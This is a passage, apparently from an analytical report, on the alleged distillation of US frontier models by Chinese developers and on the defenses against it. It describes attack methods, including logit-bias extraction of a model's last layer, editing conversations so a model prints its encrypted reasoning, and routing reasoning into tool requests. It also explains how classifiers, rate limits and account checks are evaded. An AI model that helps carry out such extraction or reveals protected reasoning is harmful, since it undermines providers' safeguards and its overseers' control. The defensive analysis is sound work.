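The other two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", aren't product names. The first may mean GPT-4o mini, released in July 2024, and the second probably means GPT-4.1 nano, released in April 2025. So at most three of the twelve models were on sale when DeepSeek released R1.

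The agencies' account is wrong about Claude Sonnet 4.5 whichever versions of DeepSeek's models they meant, because they say the collection ended in "mid-2025" and Sonnet 4.5 appeared in late September. They could have meant later versions of both models, since DeepSeek kept updating them under the same names. An R1 update in May 2025, for example, could have used data from Claude 3.7.

The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. But the figure comes from DeepSeek's report on the original V3, which it released before most of the listed models existed.

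Despite the advisory's errors, DeepSeek could have trained the original R1 on answers from GPT-4o. OpenAI has suspected it of distillation since shortly after R1 appeared. Mahmood, a witness from the America First Policy Institute, told the House committee that DeepSeek's own paper described using external data to improve R1, though external data need not come from a rival's model. The errors are still a reason to distrust the advisory's details, including those that can't be checked against known dates.

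The list for Moonshot also has odd entries. One is gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away. Another is "Nano Banana", a nickname for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, which the agencies list separately.

A more important claim about Moonshot is that it used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, had already made this accusation in July. Moonshot would have had little time to do this. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, restrictions on it began on June 12 according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, and Moonshot released K3 on July 16. However, a developer could still have added new data in the last weeks of training.

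Anthropic's September report doesn't support the claim. Anthropic says only one of its distillation cases involved Fable or a similar model, and it identifies Zhipu as the developer that targeted Fable. Its account of Moonshot mentions Opus, an older line of models. Kratsios and the agencies may have information that Anthropic lacks or chose not to publish, but they haven't shown it. In July, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman was more careful about his own company's models, saying it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from GPT, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

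### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can't verify the number of exchanges or the names attached to them. The same September report lists internet domains and a network address that anyone can look up for a network of fake dating apps, but it gives nothing similar for the distillation campaigns. Anthropic may have good reasons, since publishing the details could help the distillers hide and expose customers whose requests passed through the accounts. It does share technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud companies and authorities, so a few outsiders can compare its findings with their own.

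The government's advisory is only partly independent of Anthropic's account. The agencies repeat a detail Anthropic had published seven months earlier, that MiniMax redirected its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, because it competes with the companies it accuses and has used the campaigns to argue for chip export controls it already supported.

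The best public evidence comes from Chinese developers and researchers. In November 2026, Reuters reported on a review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. According to the findings, carried in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), distillation from American models is mainstream industrial practice in China.

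In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described how they selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and built 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to further train an Alibaba model. Alibaba researchers wrote in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in languages other than Chinese for small Qwen models. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the approach is appealing because a team pays for an expensive answer once and can then reuse it. The university and Alibaba did not respond to Reuters.

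These papers show that Chinese developers openly train on American models' answers, but they don't confirm the alleged covert campaigns. A published experiment that used five thousand answers is much smaller than a campaign of 151 million exchanges through false accounts. Reuters also found that Chinese government documents encourage distillation, partly to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but don't instruct companies to distill American models.

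### China's reply

China's government has both denied the accusations and defended the practice. In July 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the claim that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation was widespread in both countries (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*). In private talks in Chengdu that month, Chinese officials called distillation a standard technique, according to a US official quoted by AsiaOne. They said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to theft of intellectual property but made no concrete commitments.

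The ministry answered the September advisory within a day. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, written for the state-run *Global Times*, Chen and Li (2026) reported that a spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. The spokesperson called the charges groundless, accused Washington of a double standard and threatened countermeasures if the US acted on them. Chen and Li add that the agencies provided no evidence, though it would be fairer to say that the agencies made many specific claims and published nothing that would let a reader verify them.

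The charge that frontier AI companies apply a double standard has some merit. Elon Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models at least to some extent, and that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies" (Sokhansanj, 2026, *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*). CyberScoop notes that artists, authors and media organizations are suing frontier AI companies for training on their work without permission.

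The Chinese ministry's own example is weaker. It said in July that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, but Chinese developers publish many of their models for others to build on, and DeepSeek released R1 under a license that expressly allows distillation. American developers object to people breaking a provider's terms and using false accounts to get access, and a user of R1 has no reason to do either. Musk's testimony is relevant to the breaking of terms but not to the use of false accounts.

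The accused companies have said little to reporters. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters about Anthropic's June letter or the September report, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

### How much distillation helps rivals catch up

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, telling Reuters that it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. In February, Anthropic took an intermediate position, writing that the Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on American models.

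In an April 2026 White House memo, Kratsios wrote that foreign developers can't reproduce the full capabilities of American models by copying them, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). He believes they can still release products that seem comparable on selected tests and cost far less, ASIS International reports.

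Sokhansanj doubts that anyone knows how much distillation contributes. He points to Anthropic's February figures, in which DeepSeek had 150,000 exchanges, compared with 3.4 million for Moonshot and 13 million for MiniMax. Yet DeepSeek's models are among the most powerful in China. If distillation were the main source of progress, the heaviest users should have the best models.

This objection is useful against simple accounts, but the comparison is weak evidence. Anthropic counted only the exchanges with Claude that it detected, and OpenAI says that DeepSeek was collecting answers from its models as well. Fine-tuning can also achieve a lot with a small number of good examples. The Stanford team that built Alpaca used 52,000. Sokhansanj wrote in July, before Anthropic attributed 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks to DeepSeek, so the February count is no longer evidence that DeepSeek is a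 light user. It remains relevant to the models that DeepSeek had released by then.

A developer's reliance on extracted answers is easier to judge when the supply shrinks. In late November 2026, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Z.AI had missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters. One person familiar with the matter said that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. If so, Z.AI relied on answers from American models enough that getting fewer of them helped delay the release.

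The report relies on anonymous sources, and Z.AI did not immediately comment. In the same week, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, a smaller model built on an existing one, so the safeguards had not stopped its progress. The same source said that new US chip restrictions could also push GLM-5.5 into 2027. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses its computing capacity abroad. On this evidence, distillation saves Chinese developers time, but they still need many chips and their own engineering.

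Only the developers could settle the question directly, by training the same model with and without the collected answers and comparing the results. They have no reason to publish such an experiment.

### Whether copies lose the original's safeguards

American officials and companies also present unauthorized distillation as a safety problem. Anthropic argues that copies are unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards and warns that the danger grows if the copier publishes the weights. Kratsios said in his April memo that distillers can deliberately remove security protocols. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), he said they can also remove guardrails meant to keep answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking", which is more a political concern than a safety one.

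A student model trained on Claude's answers is likely to lack some of Claude's safeguards. Some of these safeguards are classifiers that run separately from the model, so the student doesn't acquire them. The student could learn Claude's habit of refusing, but only if the training data contain refusals. A copier who wants coding skill will mostly send coding problems and has good reason to discard any refusals.

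The copier may still add its own safeguards. Distillers already choose which of the teacher model's behaviors to keep. Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe" alternatives to politically sensitive questions, probably to train DeepSeek's own models to avoid those topics.

Missing safeguards matter most if the copy also gains dangerous abilities. In September, Anthropic reported from its own research that a distilled model can become more capable in biology or hacking even when the collected exchanges contain little about either subject, because general reasoning, once copied, helps across subjects. Anthropic's report gave no figures for this finding, so others can't judge how large the effect is.

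One of Anthropic's cases suggests that a model's safeguards can limit what a copier gets from it. Zhipu tried to collect hacking skills from Fable 5, which has strict safeguards in that field, and eventually gave up. It then turned to an older Claude model and another American company's top model because it thought their safeguards were weaker.

The risk from a distilled model has to be compared with the risk from the model its developer would have released anyway. Without distillation, Zhipu would still have released a model with only the safeguards that Zhipu gave it. Distillation makes the world less safe to the extent that it makes such models more capable, or makes capable ones available sooner. The safety argument therefore depends largely on how much distillation contributes to capability, which is still disputed. Sokhansanj proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation,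 a US government body that evaluates AI models, investigate whether distillation improves dangerous abilities, whether it transfers safeguards or removes them, and whether openly available models already offer the same help.

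## Limiting what the model reveals

A developer that can't tell distillers from ordinary customers can still reveal less to everyone. If a copier wants $N$ unknown numbers and each answer reveals $k$ of them, the copier needs at least $N/k$ queries, so less informative answers make copying more expensive. Distillation doesn't follow this formula exactly, because a student model needs good examples more than it needs particular numbers, but it still learns less from less informative answers. Providers have restricted logits, which most customers never looked at. They have also restricted reasoning traces, though many customers would like to see them.

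### Logits and the last layer

Logits can give away part of a model's weights. Just before a language model computes them, it has condensed the text so far into a list of $d$ numbers, the hidden vector $h$. The length of this list is the model's hidden width, typically several thousand. The last layer is a table of weights, $W$, with one row of $d$ numbers for each token in the vocabulary, and the logits are

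$$z = Wh.$$

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the logit vector $z$ has 100,000 entries, but they all depend on the same $d$ numbers, where $d$ is a few thousand. The logit vectors therefore stay within a $d$-dimensional space, however varied the prompts. Carlini and colleagues based their 2024 attack on this fact.

As an illustration, a toy model might have a hidden width of 2 and a vocabulary of only the three tokens from the Tanzania example. The table gives its logits for three prompts.

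| Token | Row of $W$ | $h=(3,3)$ | $h=(1,-2)$ | $h=(2,1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dodoma | (1, 1) | 6 | −1 | 3 |
| Dar | (1, 0) | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| purple | (1, −1) | 0 | 3 | 1 |

The copier sees only the last three columns. The third of these equals 5/9 of the first plus 1/3 of the second, and the logits for any further prompt would also be a mixture of the first two. The copier can conclude that the hidden width is 2.

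The first two columns of logits also serve as a version of $W$. They are equal to $WG$, where $G$ is a 2-by-2 matrix whose columns are the two hidden vectors. The copier can't work out $G$, because

$$Wh=(WG)(G^{-1}h),$$

so a model with the last layer $WG$ and correspondingly changed hidden vectors would produce exactly the same logits. Mathematicians say that the copier recovers $W$ "up to a linear transformation".

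For real models, Carlini and colleagues collected more than $d$ logit vectors as the columns of a matrix $Q$ and computed its singular value decomposition, $Q=U\Sigma V^{\top}$. This splits the data into independent directions, each with a singular value that measures its strength. The singular values fall sharply after the $d$-th, though rounding errors keep the rest from being exactly zero, so counting the large ones gives the hidden width. The first $d$ columns of $U\Sigma$ then give the last layer, again up to a linear transformation.

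OpenAI's API didn't return complete logit vectors. It returned the logarithms of the probabilities of the five likeliest tokens, and it also let customers add a "logit bias" to tokens they wanted the model to use more or less often. Together, the two features were enough. A copier could add the same large bias to five chosen tokens, which pushed all five to the top of the list. If one of the five is a fixed reference token $r$, then

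$$\ln p_i-\ln p_r = z_i - z_r,$$

because the bias and the softmax's common divisor cancel out. Each query gave four new logits relative to the reference, and repeating this across the vocabulary gave the whole vector.

For a vocabulary of 100,000 and a hidden width of 4,000, $W$ contains 400 million numbers, so a copier who recovers four per query needs about 100 million queries. These queries were very cheap because each requests only one token of output. Carlini and colleagues extracted the last layers of two small, old OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20 and found that their hidden widths were 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the hidden width of gpt-3.5-turbo, a model behind ChatGPT at the time, and estimated that extracting its whole last layer would cost less than $2,000.

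The prices are now mainly of historical interest, because OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after learning of the attack. Carlini and colleagues proposed, among other remedies, stopping customers from using logit bias and probabilities in the same request. The attack would still be possible, but it would take more queries. If the model always picks the highest-scoring token, a copier can measure how far another token's score is below the top by testing different biases to find the smallest one that makes the model pick that token. Each query only halves the range of possible values, so measuring one logit to within a thousandth of the original range takes about ten queries.

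A copier who receives only plain text and can't set logit bias has to go back to counting repeated answers. They would need more than four million answers to measure the 0.2% probability of "purple" in the earlier example to within about 1% of its value.

| What the API offers | Queries to measure one logit |
|---|---|
| Logit bias and five log-probabilities | 1/4 |
| Logit bias and the top token | About 10 |
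| Randomly chosen text only | Over 4 million, for "purple" |

Customers of models such as GPT-5 and Claude now get only text, as *SODA* noted in 2026, so this kind of extraction is no longer practical against those models. It could only ever copy a small part of a model, since a last layer of 400 million weights is 0.04% of a model with a trillion. But it also revealed the hidden width, which was secret and helps a rival estimate the model's size. Restricting the output to text also took away a convenient way for honest customers to see how confident the model is in its answer.

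### Why distillers want the reasoning

A distiller can do without logits but gains a lot from reasoning traces. Training on text adds one term to the loss for each token of the teacher's output. If the output for a math problem is just "42", the student gets only one or two terms, and they don't show how the teacher reached the answer. A 5,000-token trace provides 5,000 terms, which cover the intermediate steps, the abandoned approaches, and the mistakes identified along the way. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, describes these traces as a "prime target" for distillers.

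In October 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on how much of this value remains when a provider replaces the trace with a summary. The test was SWE-bench Verified, 500 real problems from open-source software projects that a model has to fix by changing the code. 许 reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, that a student model trained on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4%, while one trained on summarized traces scored 71.8%. The student trained on summaries failed about 43 more problems, an increase of 44%.

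The gap shows that summaries give some protection, but not how much a distiller can still learn from them, which depends on the student's score before distillation. A student that started at 70% would have gained almost nothing from the summaries, while one that started at 40% would have gained nearly four-fifths as much as it did from the full traces. Either way, a model that scores 71.8% is useful for coding, so hiding the traces is unlikely to make distillers give up.

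The result also covers only one teacher and one kind of task. In Jiang's experiment, described earlier, removing the reasoning halved a student's math score but left its programming score unchanged. The two findings are compatible, because fixing a bug in a large project, unlike writing a short program, requires searching through many files, and the final change doesn't show that search.

Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026) reached a result consistent with Anthropic's while trying to make distillation more efficient by shortening the traces before training. They collected about 283,000 correct traces from each of two open models and had other models compress them to between 9% and 21% of their original length. Students trained on the full traces were more accurate at every model size. But training on the compressed traces was 2 to 7.6 times as fast and produced students that gave much shorter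 answers, so a copier with little computing power might prefer the compressed traces. The compression was meant to keep what a student needs, whereas a provider can write its summaries to leave that out.

OpenAI reports a similar advantage for full traces in coding and defensive security work. In its experiment, student models first trained on either the teacher's exact traces or high-level summaries, then had a small amount of reinforcement learning (O'Shei, 2026, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*). The students trained on exact traces did better even after the reinforcement learning. OpenAI uses this result as a safety argument, since defensive security skills are also useful for attacks.

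### From open traces to encrypted ones

OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, showed customers only a summary of its reasoning when it came out in September 2024, but DeepSeek's R1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both released in early 2025, showed the reasoning itself. With Claude 4, Anthropic's API switched to returning a summary of the full reasoning, according to company documentation quoted in the forum discussion *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3*. Keeping the reasoning secret could also matter in court if it counts as a trade secret.

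A summary is enough for a person reading along, but the model needs the full trace. An agent fixing a bug may read a file, run a test and edit code in separate steps, and it works better when it has its reasoning for the earlier steps. In Anthropic's API, the customer's software sends the whole conversation back with each new request, so the trace has to pass through that software in a form the customer can't read.

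Anthropic solves this by encrypting the trace and returning it as a "thinking block" that the customer cannot read. The customer's software includes the block in the next request, Anthropic's servers decrypt it, and Claude continues with access to its earlier reasoning.

The weak point is that Claude can read the encrypted thinking block and also talks to the customer. Anthropic's help page for developers, *Preserved thinking*, explains that a user could edit the conversation before a thinking block and get Claude to print the reasoning inside, without the encryption key. OpenAI had the same kind of problem. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 30, 2026) describes an operation that the company first saw in early July. The operators manipulated their exchanges with the models until the models revealed the hidden reasoning, without breaking OpenAI's encryption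 or getting into a database. Researchers in 2026 also found weaknesses in encrypted traces.

Some distillers have tried to do without the real trace. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had given Claude finished answers and asked it to imagine the reasoning behind them and write it out step by step. Moonshot at first collected ordinary answers and later tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's traces. Imagined reasoning may leave out the false starts and corrections that make a real trace valuable, but it still connects the problem to the answer in steps that a student model can learn.

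### Tying a trace to its conversation

Anthropic's main response to the editing trick is "preserved thinking". The API now checks that each thinking block comes back with the same earlier messages, tools and system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). If anything has changed, the API returns an error. A developer can have the API delete the affected blocks instead, and Claude then answers without seeing its earlier reasoning. Either way, the distiller can no longer put a real trace into an altered conversation.

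Anthropic applies the check to everyone on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but on Fable 5.1 and the 5.5 versions of Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, it applies the check only to API accounts created on or after August 31, 2026. Anthropic started with new accounts because it sees the most distillation there. A reseller with older accounts, or with keys stolen from established customers, could still edit conversations on those four models, so the rule probably makes old accounts more valuable to distillers.

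Older Claude models can't read the traces of newer ones, according to 许. Without this rule, a distiller could have a strong model solve a problem and then pass the encrypted trace to an older model that was easier to trick into printing it.

The other restriction, on Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, is that only the account that created a thinking block, or an account linked to it, can use the block. Accounts within the same organization are linked automatically. If any other account sends the block, the API deletes it and continues with the request. Distillers had a reason to move blocks between accounts, because Anthropic might ban the account that collected them before anyone had extracted the reasoning. The rule also protects honest customers, because a thinking block can contain private information that nobody notices when checking a transcript. A stranger who finds the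 transcript can no longer ask Claude to reveal that information.

OpenAI adopted a similar design, which it describes in *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 20, 2026). O’Shei reports that when a customer edits an earlier message, OpenAI's API automatically drops the reasoning that followed it. OpenAI also checks the instructions that a model sends to outside tools. A distiller who controls a tool could otherwise have the model write its reasoning into a request to that tool, and a filter that examines only the final answer would miss it.

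### How far the harvest has fallen

Anthropic says in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on October 12, that "early evidence" suggests its new methods have cut the data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. This figure refers to the number of reasoning tokens that distillers extract, which is now 10 to 100 times lower than before, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026).

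Anthropic made this count itself and can include only the extraction it recognizes. If some distillers switched to a method it hasn't discovered, the count would miss their tokens and the defenses would look more effective than they are. Anthropic also used classifiers, account bans and charges for blocked requests in the same period, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of preserved thinking alone.

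Even if a defense cuts the number of usable traces by a very large percentage, a distiller can still have plenty of data. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. If every exchange had given Alibaba one usable trace, which is a generous assumption, a 99% cut would still leave 1.5 million traces, about five times as many as Griot and colleagues took from each of their teachers. The same cut would leave a smaller campaign such as Xiaomi's, with 400,000 exchanges, only 4,000 traces, which is much less useful. The defenses may therefore do more to stop small distillers than big ones, unless the big ones run out of accounts or money.

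Anthropic also published the figure only six weeks after the cutoff date for new accounts, which gave distillers little time to adapt. The figure doesn't yet measure how well the defenses hold up against a distiller who has studied the published rules, bought older accounts and planned a campaign around them. A count of extracted tokens doesn't cover distillers who stop trying to get the trace. They could collect Claude's summaries, final answers and visible actions, have another model fill in the reasoning between them, and keep the versions that lead to working code.

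There is some outside evidence that such defenses hinder distillers. A person familiar with Z.AI's work partly blamed increasingly effective safeguards for the delay of GLM-5.5. But 许 writes that one company's defenses may achieve little if distillers can switch to a less protected model, which is why Anthropic urged other developers and platforms to build similar ones.

OpenAI measured its progress with simulated attacks, which give results that are easier to interpret but further removed from real campaigns. O'Shei reports that attempts to extract hidden reasoning from earlier requests succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning about the current request, DoNews' *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026), a machine-written news brief, reports that the success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9% in tests with six attack models. If these figures are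 right, reasoning about the current request is now easier to extract than reasoning from earlier ones, which makes sense because tying old traces to an unedited conversation doesn't stop a model from revealing its current reasoning.

A low success rate protects less well against someone who can make many attempts. If real attempts succeeded 0.2% of the time, a million attempts would produce 2,000 traces, compared with 540,000 at the old rate of 54%. Each trace would still take 270 times as many attempts, and so cost far more, and an account that fails hundreds of times for every success is easier to notice. But OpenAI's testers may not have thought of everything that a well-funded distiller will try.

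### What honest customers lose

Preserved thinking breaks some ordinary software that, like distillers, edits earlier messages. A long task can produce more text than a model can handle, so many agents replace old messages with a short summary, which developers call compaction. Anthropic thinks compaction is probably the most common reason customers will have to change their software. Other programs insert reminders into earlier messages or change the available tools halfway through a task.

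Anthropic offers replacements for two of these practices, both still in beta. Its servers can do the compaction, and customers can add or remove tools without editing earlier messages. Customers who don't want to rewrite their software can let the API delete the affected thinking blocks, but Anthropic recommends this only as a stopgap, because Claude may then produce many more tokens, which the customer pays for. Customers who do adapt gain a little, since unchanged conversations let the API reuse more of its earlier calculations, making requests faster and cheaper. People who use Claude through Anthropic's own apps don't have to do anything.

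O’Shei objects to hiding the reasoning at all, because customers pay for reasoning tokens and need them to supervise agents that work alone. O’Shei accepts that a reasoning trace isn't always reliable but argues that it often shows the first sign of an agent going wrong, so a customer who can read it may be able to stop the agent before it deletes something important. A summary helps only if it includes that sign, and the customer can't check what it left out.

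This is a good argument against hidden traces, but less so against preserved thinking. Honest customers already couldn't read the encrypted blocks, so the new checks take no further information from them. A provider could also meet part of the objection by monitoring the full traces itself and warning the customer of problems, but the customer would then depend on the provider to look for the right ones, including those that would embarrass the provider.

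Outside researchers have a similar difficulty. In the forum discussion *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3*, one commenter tried to infer from the style of Claude's reasoning traces how Anthropic had trained it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's unsummarized reasoning was much more readable than o1's, which suggested that Anthropic had trained it on readable examples. The commenter then noticed that Anthropic wrote in its documentation for the later Sonnet 4.5 that it summarized only a small minority of traces, but didn't discuss summarization in the documentation for Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Anthropic might have left the subject out deliberately, so the commenter became less confident of the conclusion.

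Researchers who study whether a model's reasoning trace shows what actually drives its behavior need the exact text, because a summary may omit the sentence that matters. They can study open models, whose traces anyone can read in full, but the findings may not apply to the closed models that most people use. A provider could give selected researchers access to full traces under a confidentiality agreement, but other researchers would find it harder to check their results.

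## Checking accounts and auditing queries

Restrictions on logits and reasoning traces affect every customer, but a provider can also look for distillers and limit or ban them. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company detects suspicious activity, investigates it, identifies who is behind it where the evidence allows, and bans the accounts. Distillers spread their requests over thousands of accounts, so much of the work is recognizing which accounts belong together.

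### Checks at sign-up

When someone opens an account, the provider can check the email address, the payment card and the country the connection comes from. Anthropic says Alibaba's operators got nearly 5,000 accounts past its checks with disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which send traffic through household internet connections. Residential proxies also defeat regional restrictions, because the provider sees only the household's country. Most of the 5,380 accounts Moonshot used appeared to be in Singapore and Japan.

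Identity documents are harder to obtain in bulk than email addresses. In April 2025, OpenAI began asking organizations for a government-issued ID before they could use some of its most advanced models. Each ID could verify only one organization every 90 days, so a reseller who wanted 5,000 verified organizations at once would need 5,000 IDs. Resellers can pay people to lend their IDs, but this costs more than using disposable email addresses, and investigators can question the people who lent them.

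Sign-up checks don't help against a stolen API key, because its owner has already passed them. They also work less well when the distiller buys access from an intermediary. The NSA, CISA and FBI say Chinese developers send requests through cloud companies and through aggregators, which offer many companies' models in one place and automatically obscure information about the user. The model's developer may then see only one large customer and has to rely on the aggregator's checks.

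### Why limits on each account fail

Providers cap how many requests or tokens an account can use in a given time. The cap stops one customer from overloading the servers, and it would slow down a distiller who had only one account. The table shows three of Anthropic's counts per account per day.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | 3 million | 3,500 | 1 | 860 |
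| Alibaba, April 22 to June 5 | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 45 | 26 |
| Moonshot's forwarded requests | 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | 6 |

Even the highest rate, 860 exchanges a day, is one every 100 seconds. An honest programmer with a coding agent can reach that on a busy day, since the agent sends a request each time it reads a file or runs a test. A casual user might match the lowest rate. These are averages, so some accounts were probably much busier, but a distiller who knows the cap can spread the work evenly across accounts.

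A copier who wants $D$ exchanges a day under a daily cap of $L$ per account needs $D/L$ accounts. Lowering the cap to 100 would have forced Alibaba to use 30,000 accounts for its peak traffic, about nine times as many as it used, but it would also have stopped honest programmers in the middle of their work. So a provider can't lower the cap far enough to stop a well-organized copier without driving away its best customers.

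### What auditors look for

Query auditing means examining customers' requests for signs of extraction. A single request can be enough to reveal it. For example, Anthropic found distillers asking Claude to translate its earlier reasoning into other languages. One developer sent more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique for getting at the reasoning. Most failed, but the developer used the successful techniques in a larger campaign.

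Other signs appear only in an account's history. According to CyberInsider, the US agencies recommend watching for new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits, automated activity around the clock, accounts used from several internet addresses, and consumer subscriptions with as much traffic as a large company. Distillers have a financial reason to use subscriptions this way, because the more people share a flat monthly fee, the less each answer costs.

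Each of these signs has innocent explanations. A small company may leave an agent running overnight, and an employee who works at home, in the office and on trains will use several IP addresses. Combinations of signs are more informative, but *Caliber* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that heavy honest use and distributed extraction can overlap in the number and content of their queries. Providers therefore set their detectors cautiously and miss some distillers.

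Links between accounts are the best evidence against a campaign that keeps activity on each account low. Shared payment methods and coordinated timing connected DeepSeek's accounts. Auditors can also look for repeated wording, such as the fixed instruction in Alibaba's requests, though a distiller can easily have a language model reword it for each account. SecureWorld reports that campaigns also automatically strip identifying metadata from their requests. A distiller can hide each of these links, but to keep the accounts from being connected it has to hide all of them across thousands of accounts.

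### Detectors that compare queries

Researchers designed the early detectors for models that classify images. PRADA, which Juuti and colleagues published in 2019, measures how far each new query $x_i$ is from the nearest earlier query that received the same label:

$$d_i=\min_{j<i}\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert .$$

PRADA, a method for detecting model extraction, measures how much a customer's images differ from one another. It assumes that these distances roughly follow a bell curve for an honest customer. Many copiers at the time made their queries by slightly altering a few starting images, so the distances bunched together. PRADA applies a standard statistical test for a bell curve and raises an alarm when the fit is too poor. Juuti and colleagues reported that it detected all the earlier extraction attacks with no false positives.

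Distillers of language models don't need such artificial queries. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests PRADA and two later detectors, SEAT and MMD, on six ways of copying a language model. The pool of queries includes public test questions and LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real conversations with chatbots. Four of the six methods pick their queries from this pool in the same way and differ only in how they train the student model. A detector that checks only the queries can't tell those four apart, and some of the queries came from honest users.

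The newest of the three detectors, MMD, takes its name from maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the difference between two collections of data. If $s(x,y)$ is the similarity between two queries, $A$ is an account's queries and $B$ is a sample of honest queries, then

$$\text{MMD}^2=\overline{s(A,A)}+\overline{s(B,B)}-2\,\overline{s(A,B)},$$

where the bars mean averages over pairs. Suppose the average similarity is 0.40 within a suspicious account, 0.10 within the honest sample and 0.12 between the two. The result is $0.40+0.10-0.24=0.26$, while an account that resembled the honest sample would score about zero. A tax adviser who asked only about taxes would also get a high score, because the formula measures how unusual an account is and can't detect why.

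Liu and colleagues calibrated each detector on batches of honest queries, then tested it on new batches, some honest and some sent to copy the model. The effectiveness of the ten defenses they tested, three of them query detectors, varied from one attack to another. Real campaigns are harder to detect than such tests suggest because resellers mix distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers, and an account that sends few queries takes a long time to fill a batch. At six queries a day, an account like Moonshot's would need about 17 days to send 100.

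Moonshot's forwarded requests are especially hard to detect because its own customers wrote them. They were genuine questions, sent at a rate typical of a casual user. Comparing queries is unlikely to expose that kind of campaign, so a provider has to rely on links between accounts.

### Anthropic's two-stage classifier

Anthropic has a narrower detector for requests that try to extract Claude's hidden reasoning. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) describes it as a two-stage classifier with a false-positive rate below 0.1%. It protects several of Anthropic's main models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. 许 reports that the classifier has blocked requests to translate earlier reasoning or write it inside special tags, and that its performance is close to that of Anthropic's safeguards against bioweapons.

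Using two stages saves computing. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* explains the design for a different purpose, blocking dangerous requests. An earlier classifier had cut successful attempts to get around the safeguards by more than half but needed 50% more computing. Anthropic then added a first classifier that uses little computing to screen every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier that uses more. The first classifier can raise many false alarms because it doesn't refuse anything itself.

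In a made-up example, the cheap classifier catches 95% of extraction attempts and also flags 5% of honest requests. The expensive one catches 95% of the attempts that reach it and wrongly flags 2% of the honest requests that reach it. Together they catch

$$0.95\times0.95\approx 90\%$$

of the attempts and wrongly flag $0.05\times0.02=0.1\%$ of honest requests. The expensive classifier has to examine only about one request in twenty.

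Anthropic's 0.1% figure concerns honest requests, so it doesn't measure how many extraction attempts the classifier misses. The classifier also can't do much about distillers who ask ordinary questions and keep the answers. Radar Digital reports that Anthropic cautions it hasn't yet faced a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to get around all its new protections.

Customers can find out why the API blocked a request. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* lists "reasoning_extraction" among the reasons the API may return. An honest programmer can use the reason to fix their software, but a distiller testing thousands of techniques can use it to learn which ones the classifier recognizes.

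### Why most alarms can be false

A false-positive rate of 0.1% sounds very low, but extraction attempts may also be rare. Suppose that 1,000 requests in a million are extraction attempts and that a detector catches 90% of them. It flags

$$0.90\times 1{,}000=900\ \text{extraction attempts}$$

and

$$0.001\times 999{,}000=999\ \text{honest requests}.$$

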